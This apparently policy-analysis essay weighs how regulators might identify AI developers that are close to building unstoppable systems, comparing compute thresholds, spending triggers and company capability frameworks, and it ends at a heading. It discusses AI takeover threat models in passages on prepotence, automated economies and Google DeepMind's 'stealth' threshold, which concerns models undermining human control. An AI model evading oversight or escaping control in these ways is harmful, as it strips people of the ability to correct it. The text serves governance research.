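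Outsiders who know neither a model's size nor its hardware can only infer its training compute from test scores. Epoch AI does this by fitting a curve to models whose compute is public and using it to estimate the compute of others. When it tested the method on models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, and by a factor of 4.6 for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus used 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so an average-sized error could mean the true figure is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

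### Why regulators chose it

Training compute is attractive as a criterion mainly because it has tracked models' ability. As compute rises, a model's prediction error falls in a regular way that researchers call a scaling law. Models with lower error tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. Heim and Koessler concede that none of these links is exact, which makes compute a very crude proxy for risk. The evidence that compute tracks ability is fairly good for leading models. Mertens and colleagues attributed 80 to 90% of these models' performance to training compute.

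A developer plans a large training run carefully and knows roughly how much compute it will take, so an authority can learn of the model before it exists and ask for precautions such as protection against theft. Tests of the model's abilities come too late to give this notice. A cloud company could also confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's code or data.

The cost of large training runs keeps most small organisations out of scope. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips costs about $7 million for a run of 10²⁵ operations and about $70 million for one of 10²⁶, assuming optimistic prices and excluding staff and experiments. Hardware is also easier to control than ideas. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) stresses that large computing facilities are detectable, that governments can deny people access to chips, that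 computing power can be measured, and that few companies supply the hardware.

These are reasons to measure compute, but not to choose any particular threshold. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, objected that none of the policies explained why its threshold was 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ rather than higher or lower. SB 1047, a Californian bill with a threshold of 10²⁶ that the governor vetoed in 2024, drew the same complaint. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, most of the bill's supporters defended the number as a rough way to cover whatever came after GPT-4 and its contemporaries. No research had shown that models become especially dangerous at that threshold.

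### How many models and developers are above the lines

Epoch AI's list contains 33 public models at or above 10²⁵, from 12 developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Inflection, ByteDance, Zhipu, Huawei and Saudi Aramco. The European threshold therefore already covers an oil company as well as the leading AI laboratories. Only two models have estimates above 10²⁶: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10²⁶, which Epoch AI labels speculative. Epoch AI thinks another 22 models are below 10²⁵ but cannot rule out that they are higher.

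*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how these numbers will grow. It assumes that the compute used for AI will grow about 4.1-fold a year and that 30 to 40% of it will go into training models for release. It then divides that training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives the median forecasts for the total number of models released by each date, with 90% intervals in brackets.

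| Training compute above | On Epoch AI's list | Kumar and Manning, end of 2026 | Kumar and Manning, end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 33 | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

The intervals are wide partly because it is uncertain how much of each year's training compute goes into the largest run. At most two developers can work at the same scale if that run takes half of the compute, and up to 20 can if it takes 5%. Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020–2023, and every observed count fell inside their intervals. However, they had fitted the method to data that included those years, which weakens the test.

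Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives similar numbers. Its median projection is about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in the conservative scenario and 80 in the aggressive one. The agreement is only modest support, since both forecasts rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models.

For finding capable groups, the number of developers matters more than the number of models. The developers on Epoch AI's list have between two and three models each. If that ratio held, 165 models would come from about 60 developers, which is manageable for a registry but a lot for thorough audits. The forecasts also include models from countries where a given law doesn't apply, and they leave out companies that modify someone else's model.

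### The missing figures for 2026

The newest entries on Epoch AI's list date from mid-2025. There appear to be no public estimates of training compute with a stated method for the closed frontier models of 2026, only guesses, such as the forum post *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*. Outsiders therefore cannot check which of the current leading models are above 10²⁶, or by how much.

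The earlier figures were already weak for closed models. Epoch AI rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision, and for eight models it gives no figure, only reasons to think they exceed 10²⁵. Some of its evidence comes from the companies. Willison (2025), a software developer's blog, reproduces a note by the writer Ethan Mollick, whom Anthropic contacted after he published an article about Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The company told him that the model would not count as a 10²⁶ model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Epoch AI's estimate for the model, 3.4 × 10²⁵, also rests on Anthropic's comments about its cost. Anthropic may well be right, but its own statements are then being used to check its compute.

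A whole company's computing capacity is easier to estimate, because data centres consume visible amounts of power and companies publish accounts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives figures for five developers at the end of 2025, in units equivalent to one Nvidia H100 chip. The medians range from 615,000 for SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) to about 1.7 million for OpenAI. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed. At 40% of that speed, OpenAI's chips could together reach 10²⁶ FLOP in under two days, and SpaceXAI's in under five.

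No company would use its chips that way. About half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to serving customers, and the machines are spread across many sites. Still, the calculation shows that all five had enough hardware to cross either threshold many times over, whatever they actually trained. These figures are better evidence of which groups are capable than a disputed estimate for one model.

### Ability that comes from elsewhere

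A threshold on training compute makes most sense if training determines how capable a model is. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, weakened that assumption because it performs better when it uses more compute to answer a question. It was one of the first reasoning models, which learn by trial and error to write out long chains of thought before they answer. Other developers soon copied the approach.

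A limit on training compute doesn't count inference compute, the computing used to run a model after it is trained. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning uses 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. This is a tiny fraction of what a training run uses, and a group could use far more on a single valuable problem. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model below the training threshold could therefore become as powerful as those above it. A threshold that included inference would depend on how people use a model as well as how its developer made it, and would be harder to administer.

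Inference compute can substitute for training compute only up to a point. Gains from inference level off until researchers find better ways to use it, and most of a 100,000-fold increase would probably be wasted on a model at GPT-4's level. A billion answers of the length above would also take 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of the European threshold, so a group that relied on inference to run a large automated research effort would still need many chips. This objection is therefore much stronger against training compute as a measure of models than against computing as a measure of groups.

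Compute thresholds can also miss capable small models. OpenAI released o1-mini alongside o1, and Ball and Ramakrishnan report that it outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics. A few months later, its successor, o3-mini, matched o1 in those subjects. Epoch AI thinks both small models were probably trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. If so, neither the American nor the European thresholds would have covered them, though OpenAI would still have been covered because of its larger models.

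Hooker collected earlier examples, including Llama-3 8B, which easily beat Falcon 180B on a public ranking of language models despite having 22 times fewer parameters. The parameter counts exaggerate the difference in training compute, because small models often train on much more text. By the formula, training Llama-3 8B on 15 trillion tokens took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP and training Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion took 3.8 × 10²⁴, about five times as much. The result still counts against treating compute as a measure of ability, but both models were well below either threshold, in a range where compute has always been a poorer guide.

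Evidence from frontier models is less favorable to compute thresholds. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, defended thresholds because the best language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. In September 2025, Epoch AI argued that OpenAI's GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model had used. Assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

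Epoch AI's figure for GPT-5 covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thought OpenAI had probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 if experiments are included, since the company's spending on research compute was rising from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Compute for the final run fell between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 even though OpenAI became more capable. Epoch AI expected the drop to be temporary and predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but without an estimate of its training compute, nobody outside the company can tell whether the prediction was right.

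### What should count as training

The formula covers one uninterrupted run on one set of data, but developers now follow this main run, called pretraining, with further training to make the model follow instructions, reason or use tools. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pretraining. They argue that scaling laws describe pretraining, that later training usually used about 1% as much compute, and that repeating the calculation after every adjustment to a model would be impractical. A recital to the AI Act instead suggests adding up all compute meant to improve the model before release, including compute for fine-tuning and for producing synthetic data (training material written by other models).

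The argument from size is now much weaker. Ball and Ramakrishnan report industry estimates that training after pretraining takes 10 to 20% of total training compute, and many observers expect the share to rise. Its effect on ability can be much larger than its share of compute. Heim and Koessler themselves cite findings that improvements after pretraining can raise ability as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining, just below the European threshold, might then perform like one trained with 4.5 × 10²⁵ to 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Heim and Koessler would allow for this when setting the threshold and when testing the finished model.

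Whether a developer has to report a model can depend on which compute counts. In an invented example, a developer uses 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on pretraining, 1.5 × 10²⁵ on later training, and 1.5 × 10²⁵ on a run that fails. It also uses 1.2 × 10²⁵ to generate 15 trillion tokens of synthetic data with a 400-billion-parameter model. The total is 7.5 × 10²⁵ if only pretraining counts and 11.7 × 10²⁵ if everything does. Under a limit of 10²⁶, the developer doesn't have to report the model if only pretraining and later training count, since they total 9 × 10²⁵. If the synthetic data also count, the total rises to 10.2 × 10²⁵ and the developer has to report it.

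Heim and Koessler think such details are not critical while training compute quadruples every year. At that rate, a developer would close the gap between the narrowest and widest totals in about four months, so a narrow rule would usually delay oversight briefly rather than prevent it. This argument assumes that a developer's models keep growing, so it does not cover one that holds pretraining steady and improves its models by other means, as OpenAI may have done with GPT-5.

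Ball and Ramakrishnan list further cases that a legal definition would have to settle:

- When a run fails and restarts from a saved copy, the repeated work could count once or twice. Computing spent on an experimental technique that did nothing for the model could count in full or not at all.
- If models learn continuously while people use them, training compute might have to include all the computing that runs them. Almost any popular model would then cross the line eventually.
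- A developer might use a model above the line to discover a more efficient design, then train a new model with that design below the line. The new model owes its abilities to the old one, but so might many later models, and human researchers may have contributed too.

The last case is closest to the concern behind capacity oversight criteria, because a group with automated researchers could become much more capable even though the rule didn't cover its newest model.

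There is a similar choice about whether to count successive releases as one model or several when they share a pretraining run. The forum post about Claude Opus 4.8, for example, contains a guess that Anthropic built it on the pretraining run of Opus 4.0. Epoch AI counts such releases as one model, as it does with DeepSeek's R1 and the V3 model it was built on. The choice makes little difference to a register of developers, since one large model is enough to put a group on the list.

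How a rule counts compute matters a lot when one group modifies a model that another group trained. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of pretraining compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A group that downloaded Llama 3.1-405B and modified it using 1% of the original training compute would use 3.8 × 10²³ FLOP. That is far below the European threshold, but the group would have a model above it. A rule that counts only the group's own compute would miss this group, while a rule that also counts the compute used to train the original model would cover anyone who made a trivial change to it.

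### The dispute over a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept most of these difficulties but defend compute as a first filter. Regulators would use it to identify models that deserve attention and to require their developers to study the risks. Tests and risk assessments would then determine what precautions each model needs. They argue for the general principle that a crude measure should trigger light, reversible duties, and that heavier duties need a better measure. The EU's Digital Services Act works somewhat like this. It uses user numbers as a rough proxy for potential harm and places additional duties on online platforms that reach 45 million monthly users in the Union.

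Hooker concluded in 2024 that compute thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". In her view, researchers are bad at predicting which abilities appear at which scale, and the relationship between compute and performance changes too fast for a fixed number. Familiar harms such as toxic text and leaked personal data already occur in much smaller models. She proposed a threshold that changes with each year's models, and an index that combines several measures instead of compute alone. Heim and Koessler responded that she raised relevant challenges but neglected what thresholds are for.

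The two sides agree that compute predicts risk poorly. Hooker treats this as a reason to distrust thresholds, whereas Heim and Koessler ask whether any other measure is available early, cheap to check and hard to fake. An index of test results would probably track risk more closely, but it could not be calculated until the model existed. Hooker's point about familiar harms matters less for prepotence, because the ability to write offensive text does not bring a system closer to being unstoppable. Her point about prediction is more relevant, because if nobody knows which abilities appear at 10²⁶ FLOP, we can't rule out prepotence at or below that level.

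The papers disagree about stronger uses of compute thresholds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute should never determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes using compute limits in just that way to pause AI development, because tests cannot cover every danger an advanced system might pose. It also says regulators should be able to revise the limits quickly. Tests do have that weakness, but compute is still not accurate enough to be the basis for a ban, the use in which mistakes hurt harmless developers most.

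By 2025 the debate had shifted from where to set the threshold to whether a property of a single model can serve as the trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that it can and would cover large developers as companies instead, though they concede that nobody has found a model property that works better than compute. The 2026 study of hardware-level governance repeats Hooker's warning and adds that distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets a developer get similar abilities with much less compute.

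### Is a crude proxy good enough for registration?

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Hadfield-Menell and Krueger (Critch's co-author) offer a way to keep compute thresholds despite their faults. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They argue that uncertainty about risk can justify delaying a ban, but that process rules should come sooner because they produce the missing evidence. Registration is a process rule, so a badly placed threshold would make some companies do paperwork that lawmakers didn't intend for them.

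Registration seems unlikely to burden harmless developers much. Suppose that registering a model takes 40 hours of staff time. Registering all 165 models that Kumar and Manning expect above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 would then take 6,600 hours, roughly the annual work of four people. Even if registration took ten times as long, the staff time would cost little compared with training the models.

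The argument is weaker for capable groups that fall below the threshold, because they don't register and the authority learns nothing about them. Since registration takes little time, lawmakers could miss fewer of these groups by lowering the threshold. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10²³ in May 2025, and registering them would have taken about 13,000 hours on the same assumption. A threshold of 10²³ would also cover the group that fine-tuned Llama 3.1-405B with 1% of its original compute. But a 10²³ training run costs only about $70,000 at Heim and Koessler's prices, so the register would soon fill with universities and small companies, and it would still miss a group that stole a finished model.

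Training compute can serve as a trigger for registration even if it tracks danger only loosely, but the law has to define it precisely so that each developer knows whether it must register and the authority can tell when one should have. If the law doesn't say whether synthetic data and failed runs count, two developers with identical models could in good faith reach different conclusions about whether to register. For closed models, the authority would need records from the developer or its cloud provider, because public estimates are too rough to show that a developer failed to register.

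The defence covers only light duties, but lawmakers have gone further. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the AI Act also requires developers to evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. SB 1047 would have imposed a legal duty to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm. Casper and colleagues respond to fears of creeping regulation by saying that policymakers would adopt stronger rules only if the evidence persuaded them. That is a fair answer about how laws develop, but each heavier duty would need its own justification for using compute as the trigger.

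Casper and colleagues would also require developers to register frontier systems that they never release. Epoch AI's list and both forecasts leave out these systems, though a model that a company keeps for its own research may add more to the company's capacity than anything it sells.

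## Should duties attach to the company rather than the model?

A training compute threshold covers a developer only once it trains a model that exceeds the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead cover a developer based on its annual spending on AI research, regardless of the properties of any single model. The duties would then extend to all of the company's frontier work, including models it never releases.

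### Risks that no single model carries

Some dangers come from how a company operates. It might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds its own models. It might hire someone who sabotages its internal safety systems, or quietly abolish the checks meant to prevent this. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that rules about how a developer handles its models would address none of these failures.

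Other dangers come from combinations. Suppose a company's best model can work on its own for long periods but lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, which a weaker model in the same company has. The two together might be unsafe even if each is fairly safe alone. Hundreds of small models working in parallel raise a similar problem, since each may have taken little compute to train. If a company uses a model only internally, for instance to trade on financial markets, the risk also depends on the company's staff, strategies and other software.

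Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug manufacturers. American law regulates medicines product by product, because a pill doesn't usually become riskier through anything the manufacturer does after it leaves the factory. It regulates banks largely as institutions, because a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky. The comparison with banks suits models that a company runs on its own servers, where it can change them and must keep defending them against new attacks. It is weaker for open-weight models, which permanently leave the developer's control, as a pill does, so supervising the company after release can't recall a dangerous model.

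Covering companies also spares lawmakers from defining when an updated model counts as a new one. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that developers already adjust their models almost weekly, and that future models may learn continuously. He expects the corporate entity to become outdated as a unit of regulation much more slowly than the model. A covered company could report at fixed intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in its systems, and report especially risky decisions in between. It would still have to work out how to detect those abilities.

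Ball would make oversight voluntary. Under his plan, a government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards, and developers that joined one would be audited every year. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of a model generally could not sue its developer. This protection would do little for a laboratory with no customers. It also would not cover harm from models that a company uses itself, so a developer that kept its most capable system in-house would have less reason to join than one that sold it. The scheme would therefore appeal least to some of the groups that it is most important for capacity oversight to find.

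### A billion dollars a year

The sample law in Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper covers any "individual or entity" that spent more than $1 billion on covered AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Covered work means developing or training advanced models on large, varied datasets, with the express or foreseeable aim of giving them abilities comparable or superior to typical human thinking across many fields. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer this wording only as an illustration. Lawmakers could choose a different amount, count only spending on compute, or combine several conditions.

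Counting planned spending would cover a fast-growing project before its accounts showed a full year of heavy spending. If a group's budget rose from $300 million one year to $3 billion the next, a rule based only on past spending would not apply until the second year was over. However, plans are harder to check than accounts, and a group can revise them at any time.

The reference to broad human-like ability excludes software that only processes insurance claims or recognises faces. It could also exclude a system that might become unstoppable through persuasion or rapid copying alone. A group that spent $2 billion on a system that could only negotiate could argue that it fell outside the definition. A law concerned with prepotence would need to add abilities like these to the list.

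Lawmakers could also cover a company because of a model it has trained, but impose duties on the whole company. Ball and Ramakrishnan's example is a law covering any developer that has trained at least one model with 10²⁶ FLOP, or with $100 million of compute. They call this a sensible intermediate step. Such a law would bring a company's security and internal research under oversight, but only after the company had trained a large enough model. Disputes over how to count compute would also remain.

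A company could try to avoid a spending threshold by splitting itself up. Three affiliates that spent $400 million each would all fall below a $1 billion threshold, though together they spent $1.2 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have dealt with this tactic before. Courts sometimes disregard the legal separation between a company and its owners, and bank regulators look at whether firms are under common control. Only five to ten American firms build frontier systems, so a suspicious split would be easy to notice. This reply is convincing for well-known companies, but less so for secret projects.

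The more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to groups well behind the frontier, which a high spending threshold would miss. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that the leading firms would still create distinctive risks and need their own rules. That justifies covering the leading firms, but they write that they "do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate everyone else. They mention strict limits on using and possessing powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. They also favour heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. If a smaller group could build a prepotent system a few years after the leaders, Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal would work as an early warning but would not be a complete criterion.

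### Four kinds of threshold

After vetoing SB 1047, California's governor asked a group of academics for advice on regulating frontier AI. In their answer, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, sort thresholds by what they measure:

- Developer-level thresholds measure the organisation, for instance by counting its employees. American workplace-safety rules exempt businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping certain injury records.
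- Cost-level thresholds measure the resources that go into a model, such as money or training compute.
- Model-level thresholds measure what the finished model can do, such as how well it finds software vulnerabilities. A limit on lead in children's products works similarly, because a laboratory tests the product itself.
- Impact-level thresholds measure a model's effects in the world, for instance by counting its commercial users.

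Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to start from the purpose of a rule. Counting employees or revenue makes sense if the goal is to spare small businesses from paperwork, but testing for a dangerous ability makes more sense if the goal is to prevent its misuse. Lawmakers should then ask how early anyone can measure the chosen quantity, whether people agree on how to measure it, and whether outsiders can check the result. Outside checks matter because, as experience with an earlier AI rule in New York illustrates, many companies may conclude that a law doesn't cover them if they alone decide.

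They find problems with every kind of threshold. Like Heim and Koessler, they see compute as a first filter at most. Test results and effects on the public are more closely related to what safety rules are meant to address, but experts disagree about which tests to trust, and the developer of an open model may not know who uses it. An impact threshold also has a problem for capacity oversight, because a system used only inside a laboratory has no outside users to count.

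They are most doubtful about generic developer-level thresholds. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a small organisation can build a very influential model, and even OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI may look small by headcount. A threshold on company size could also cover giant firms in other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

Only one of the three complaints applies to Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, which appeared three weeks later. Its threshold is based on AI research spending, so it leaves out a giant retailer's other business and ignores headcount. The complaint about DeepSeek still applies, because a group that makes a strong model cheaply can stay below any spending threshold set high enough to spare small companies.

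### Revenue, spending, valuation and staff

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is a useful test of these measures. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in 2024 to build safe superintelligence. In late July 2026, SSI had no product and had never given a public demonstration, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026), yet investors valued it at about $32 billion. A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that SSI had raised $7 billion in total and that its first model might be close.

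Revenue is a reasonable guide to which companies can afford to comply with a law, and companies already keep records of it. But a laboratory can build a powerful system long before it sells anything. SSI originally meant to sell nothing until it had reached superintelligence, so its revenue would not have reflected its progress. A company's total revenue can also include sales unrelated to AI.

Research spending is a better guide to capacity because it shows effort before there is a result, but it doesn't measure skill. If one group gets five times as much from each dollar as another, it can do for $300 million what costs the other $1.5 billion. A $1 billion threshold would cover only the less skilled group. An authority would also need access to private accounts. Outsiders can't tell from the $7 billion SSI has raised whether it spent $500 million or $2 billion last year.

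Spending can also understate a group's resources. Nvidia invested in SSI in July 2026, and the agreement gives the laboratory access to Nvidia's newest computing platform. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, reports that SSI expects to have ten times as much compute within 12 months. If an investor supplies computing at a discount or in exchange for shares, a spending rule has to count it at the market price. Otherwise two groups that do identical work could fall on opposite sides of the threshold because they paid for their computing differently.

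A valuation reflects what investors expect. JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer's Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal, describes how the valuation of Safe Superintelligence (SSI) rose from $5 billion to $30 billion within months, while the company had about 20 employees and nothing to sell. Market sentiment could change such a figure even if the laboratory's work stayed the same. Still, a valuation may reflect a developer's skill in ways that revenue and spending do not. Exame reports that Nvidia agreed to invest only after receiving rare access to SSI's secret research. An authority judging skill would do better to seek similar access than to rely on the investors' valuation.

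SSI was one of the world's most important AI companies by valuation, but it had only about 20 employees. JNS compares this with more than 1,000 each at OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither valuation nor headcount could establish how close SSI was to a powerful system.

### Four triggers and five groups

The table compares four triggers using illustrative thresholds: 10²⁶ FLOP to train one model, $1 billion in total annual revenue, $1 billion in annual AI research spending, and possession of 100,000 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100. At 40% of full speed, that many chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a month.

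| Group | Training compute | Revenue | AI research spending | Chips held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading commercial laboratory | Covers it, unless it improves its models without a large enough run | Covers it | Covers it | Misses it if it rents its chips |
| SSI, a laboratory with no product as of July 2026 | Misses it if it has run only experiments | Misses it | Probably covers it after Nvidia's investment | Misses it if it uses only cloud computing |
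| Large company that does little AI research | Rightly leaves it out | Covers it needlessly | Rightly leaves it out | Covers it needlessly if it has many chips for other work |
| Open-weight developer in another country | Misses it if its methods are efficient | Misses it if it gives its models away | Misses it if it works cheaply | Misses it if the authority cannot inspect foreign sites |
| State or university project | Covers a large run, if the law binds public bodies | Misses a state project; covers a rich university needlessly | Misses it if free computing doesn't count | Covers a supercomputing centre, whatever its work |

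Revenue is the worst criterion of the three, because it misses groups that have nothing to sell and covers rich organisations that have no interest in building advanced AI. Research spending places unnecessary duties on fewer organisations. It usually errs by missing groups that are unusually skilled, receive free resources or keep their accounts where the authority can't inspect them. Training compute misses groups whose ability comes from many experiments or from someone else's model, rather than from one very large training run.

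A rule based on how many chips a company owns could miss developers that rent them. SSI had been developing its systems on Google's cloud, so such a rule would have identified Google instead of SSI. A better rule would count the computing power a group can use, including what it rents. This would still cover universities that use their computers to study the climate, but they could explain that on a form.

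No choice of trigger solves the problem of foreign developers. A law might apply to their models when people use them inside the country, but the authority would still struggle to obtain the developers' accounts or inspect their machines. Once a foreign developer publishes its model's parameters, domestic groups can also download them and gain much of the same ability.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's phrase "individual or entity" seems broad enough to cover a university, but a statute should state whether it also covers the government's own laboratories. Otherwise, an army that trained a powerful model on machines it already owned might escape every duty that a company in the same position would have.

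Combining triggers can make a law miss fewer capable groups but cover more incapable ones, or the reverse. Suppose a spending rule and a computing rule each miss 20% of capable groups, and their mistakes are independent. A law that covers groups meeting either condition would miss 4%, while one that requires both would miss 36%. An either-or rule therefore suits registration, where an unnecessary entry does little harm, and requiring both makes more sense for audits. In practice the mistakes overlap, because a secret state project could escape both rules for the same reason, so an either-or rule would miss more than 4%.

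### When no single group has the capacity

All four triggers fail in Critch and Krueger's example of uncoordinated development, in which Group A's system becomes prepotent by finding an algorithm that Group B has published. Group B might be three people with laptops, too small a group for the law to cover. Group A might be large enough to be covered, but examiners who assessed it before Group B published the algorithm would have correctly concluded that it could not build a prepotent system.

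Checking groups together instead of separately would quickly become impossible. Among 20 groups there are 190 pairs, and more than a million combinations of any size. Publication makes the problem easier, because every group can use what any group has published. If *G* is the set of capacities that one group has privately and *P* is the set that anyone can obtain, the authority should ask whether

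*G* ∪ *P*

contains everything needed for a prepotent system. This takes 20 checks rather than a million, though the authority has to repeat them whenever *P* grows in an important way. It also has to know what would be sufficient, which nobody yet does.

A criterion for single groups can partly address this problem. If Group A had registered and described what its system could not yet do, the authority could re-examine the system when someone published a method that filled the gap. A threshold on training compute might never trigger that second examination, because Group A's system could adopt the method without a large new training run. Duties on the company as a whole would be more useful, but even monthly reports would come too late if the system found and used the method within hours. Group A would need to prevent its system from adopting outside methods until people had reviewed them.

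Placing the duty on Group B would be much harder. Its members may not know that Group A's private system exists, let alone what it lacks. An authority would have to review huge numbers of harmless publications to catch the rare dangerous one, and the delay would mostly affect small research groups.

Critch and Krueger add that people in both groups might foresee the danger and carry on, because each group's own incentives favour continuing. They compare this to countries that keep emitting carbon dioxide, and warn that the world could accumulate "AI pollution", freely available pieces of AI technology that someone or something eventually combines. Company audits can miss this build-up even when every company is within its limits, so somebody also has to assess what is publicly available, as Critch and Krueger propose doing for algorithms and hardware.

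These assessments would not be enough for another of Critch and Krueger's cases, in which automated companies gradually replace human ones. They might start in finance and supply chains, then move into mining, oil drilling and forestry. If together they could sustain and expand an economy without people, humanity would lose its bargaining power over them, and the machine economy as a whole could be prepotent. Each company might be small, buy its AI from a supplier and spend nothing on research, so no threshold for AI developers would cover it. This could also happen without any newly published algorithm.

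A government could watch for this only by measuring the whole economy, for instance by estimating how much essential production would continue if people stopped taking part. Bank supervisors do something similar in macroprudential regulation, monitoring the stability of the financial system as well as the health of each bank. Ball thinks the largest AI firms will need this kind of supervision because so much else will depend on their services. It seems even more necessary for a machine economy, where the danger may not lie in any one firm. Critch and Krueger would also try to prevent the situation by finding ways to keep people economically relevant.

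They also describe how a system that people could once have stopped could become unstoppable without any change to it or its developer, if a war or some other disaster weakened humanity's ability to respond. Measuring the developer's revenue, spending or chips would not detect this. A register of powerful systems would still help, because a government could use it to decide which ones to restrict or shut down while it still had the means.

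## Can tests of AI models show which groups are close?

A capability trigger imposes a duty on a group once its models can do some specified thing, such as AI research without human help. It depends on what the group has achieved, whereas money and chips show only the resources it has. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already set capability thresholds for themselves in published safety frameworks, and promise stronger precautions when a model reaches one. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) compares such "if-then commitments" to a rough first version of a product, which a company releases early and keeps revising.

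### Thresholds in company frameworks

The table gives each company's definitions for AI research and for loss of control. Anthropic's definitions date from 2026, OpenAI's from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules.

| Developer | AI research | Loss of control |
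|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve | A written argument in eight claims, one being that models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities |
| OpenAI | High: the model helps each researcher as much as a mid-career research engineer would. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for months | No set levels; long-range autonomy and evasion of safeguards are subjects for research |
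| Google DeepMind | Use of the model speeds up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates, or the model can do the work of any AI research team at Google at similar cost | The model has enough awareness of its situation, and enough stealth, that the company cannot rule out its undermining human control |

Under these definitions, the same facts could trigger one company's precautions but not another's. If AI doubled the pace of progress at all three companies, Anthropic would have reached its threshold for AI research. OpenAI would still be far from the fivefold speedup required for its Critical level, and Google DeepMind would have to decide whether a doubling was substantial. An authority that wanted to treat developers equally would need its own definition.

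The frameworks also differ in how they cover the other abilities that could make a system prepotent. Google DeepMind has a threshold for harmful manipulation, but OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked abilities in the 2025 version of its framework and treats autonomous replication only as a research topic.

Anthropic's recent experience illustrates how hard even a numerical threshold is to apply. The company revised its threshold for automated research in its August *Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2026). *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic stated in a filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. In a document dated one day earlier, the company judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain.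 The two statements are compatible, since the earlier one is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading. The filing is closer to what capacity oversight needs, because it concerns what the company will soon be able to make.

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, had access to private data behind the August report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. A legal duty based on this threshold might therefore have begun in July or November, depending on who decided when it was crossed.

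### Technological autonomy

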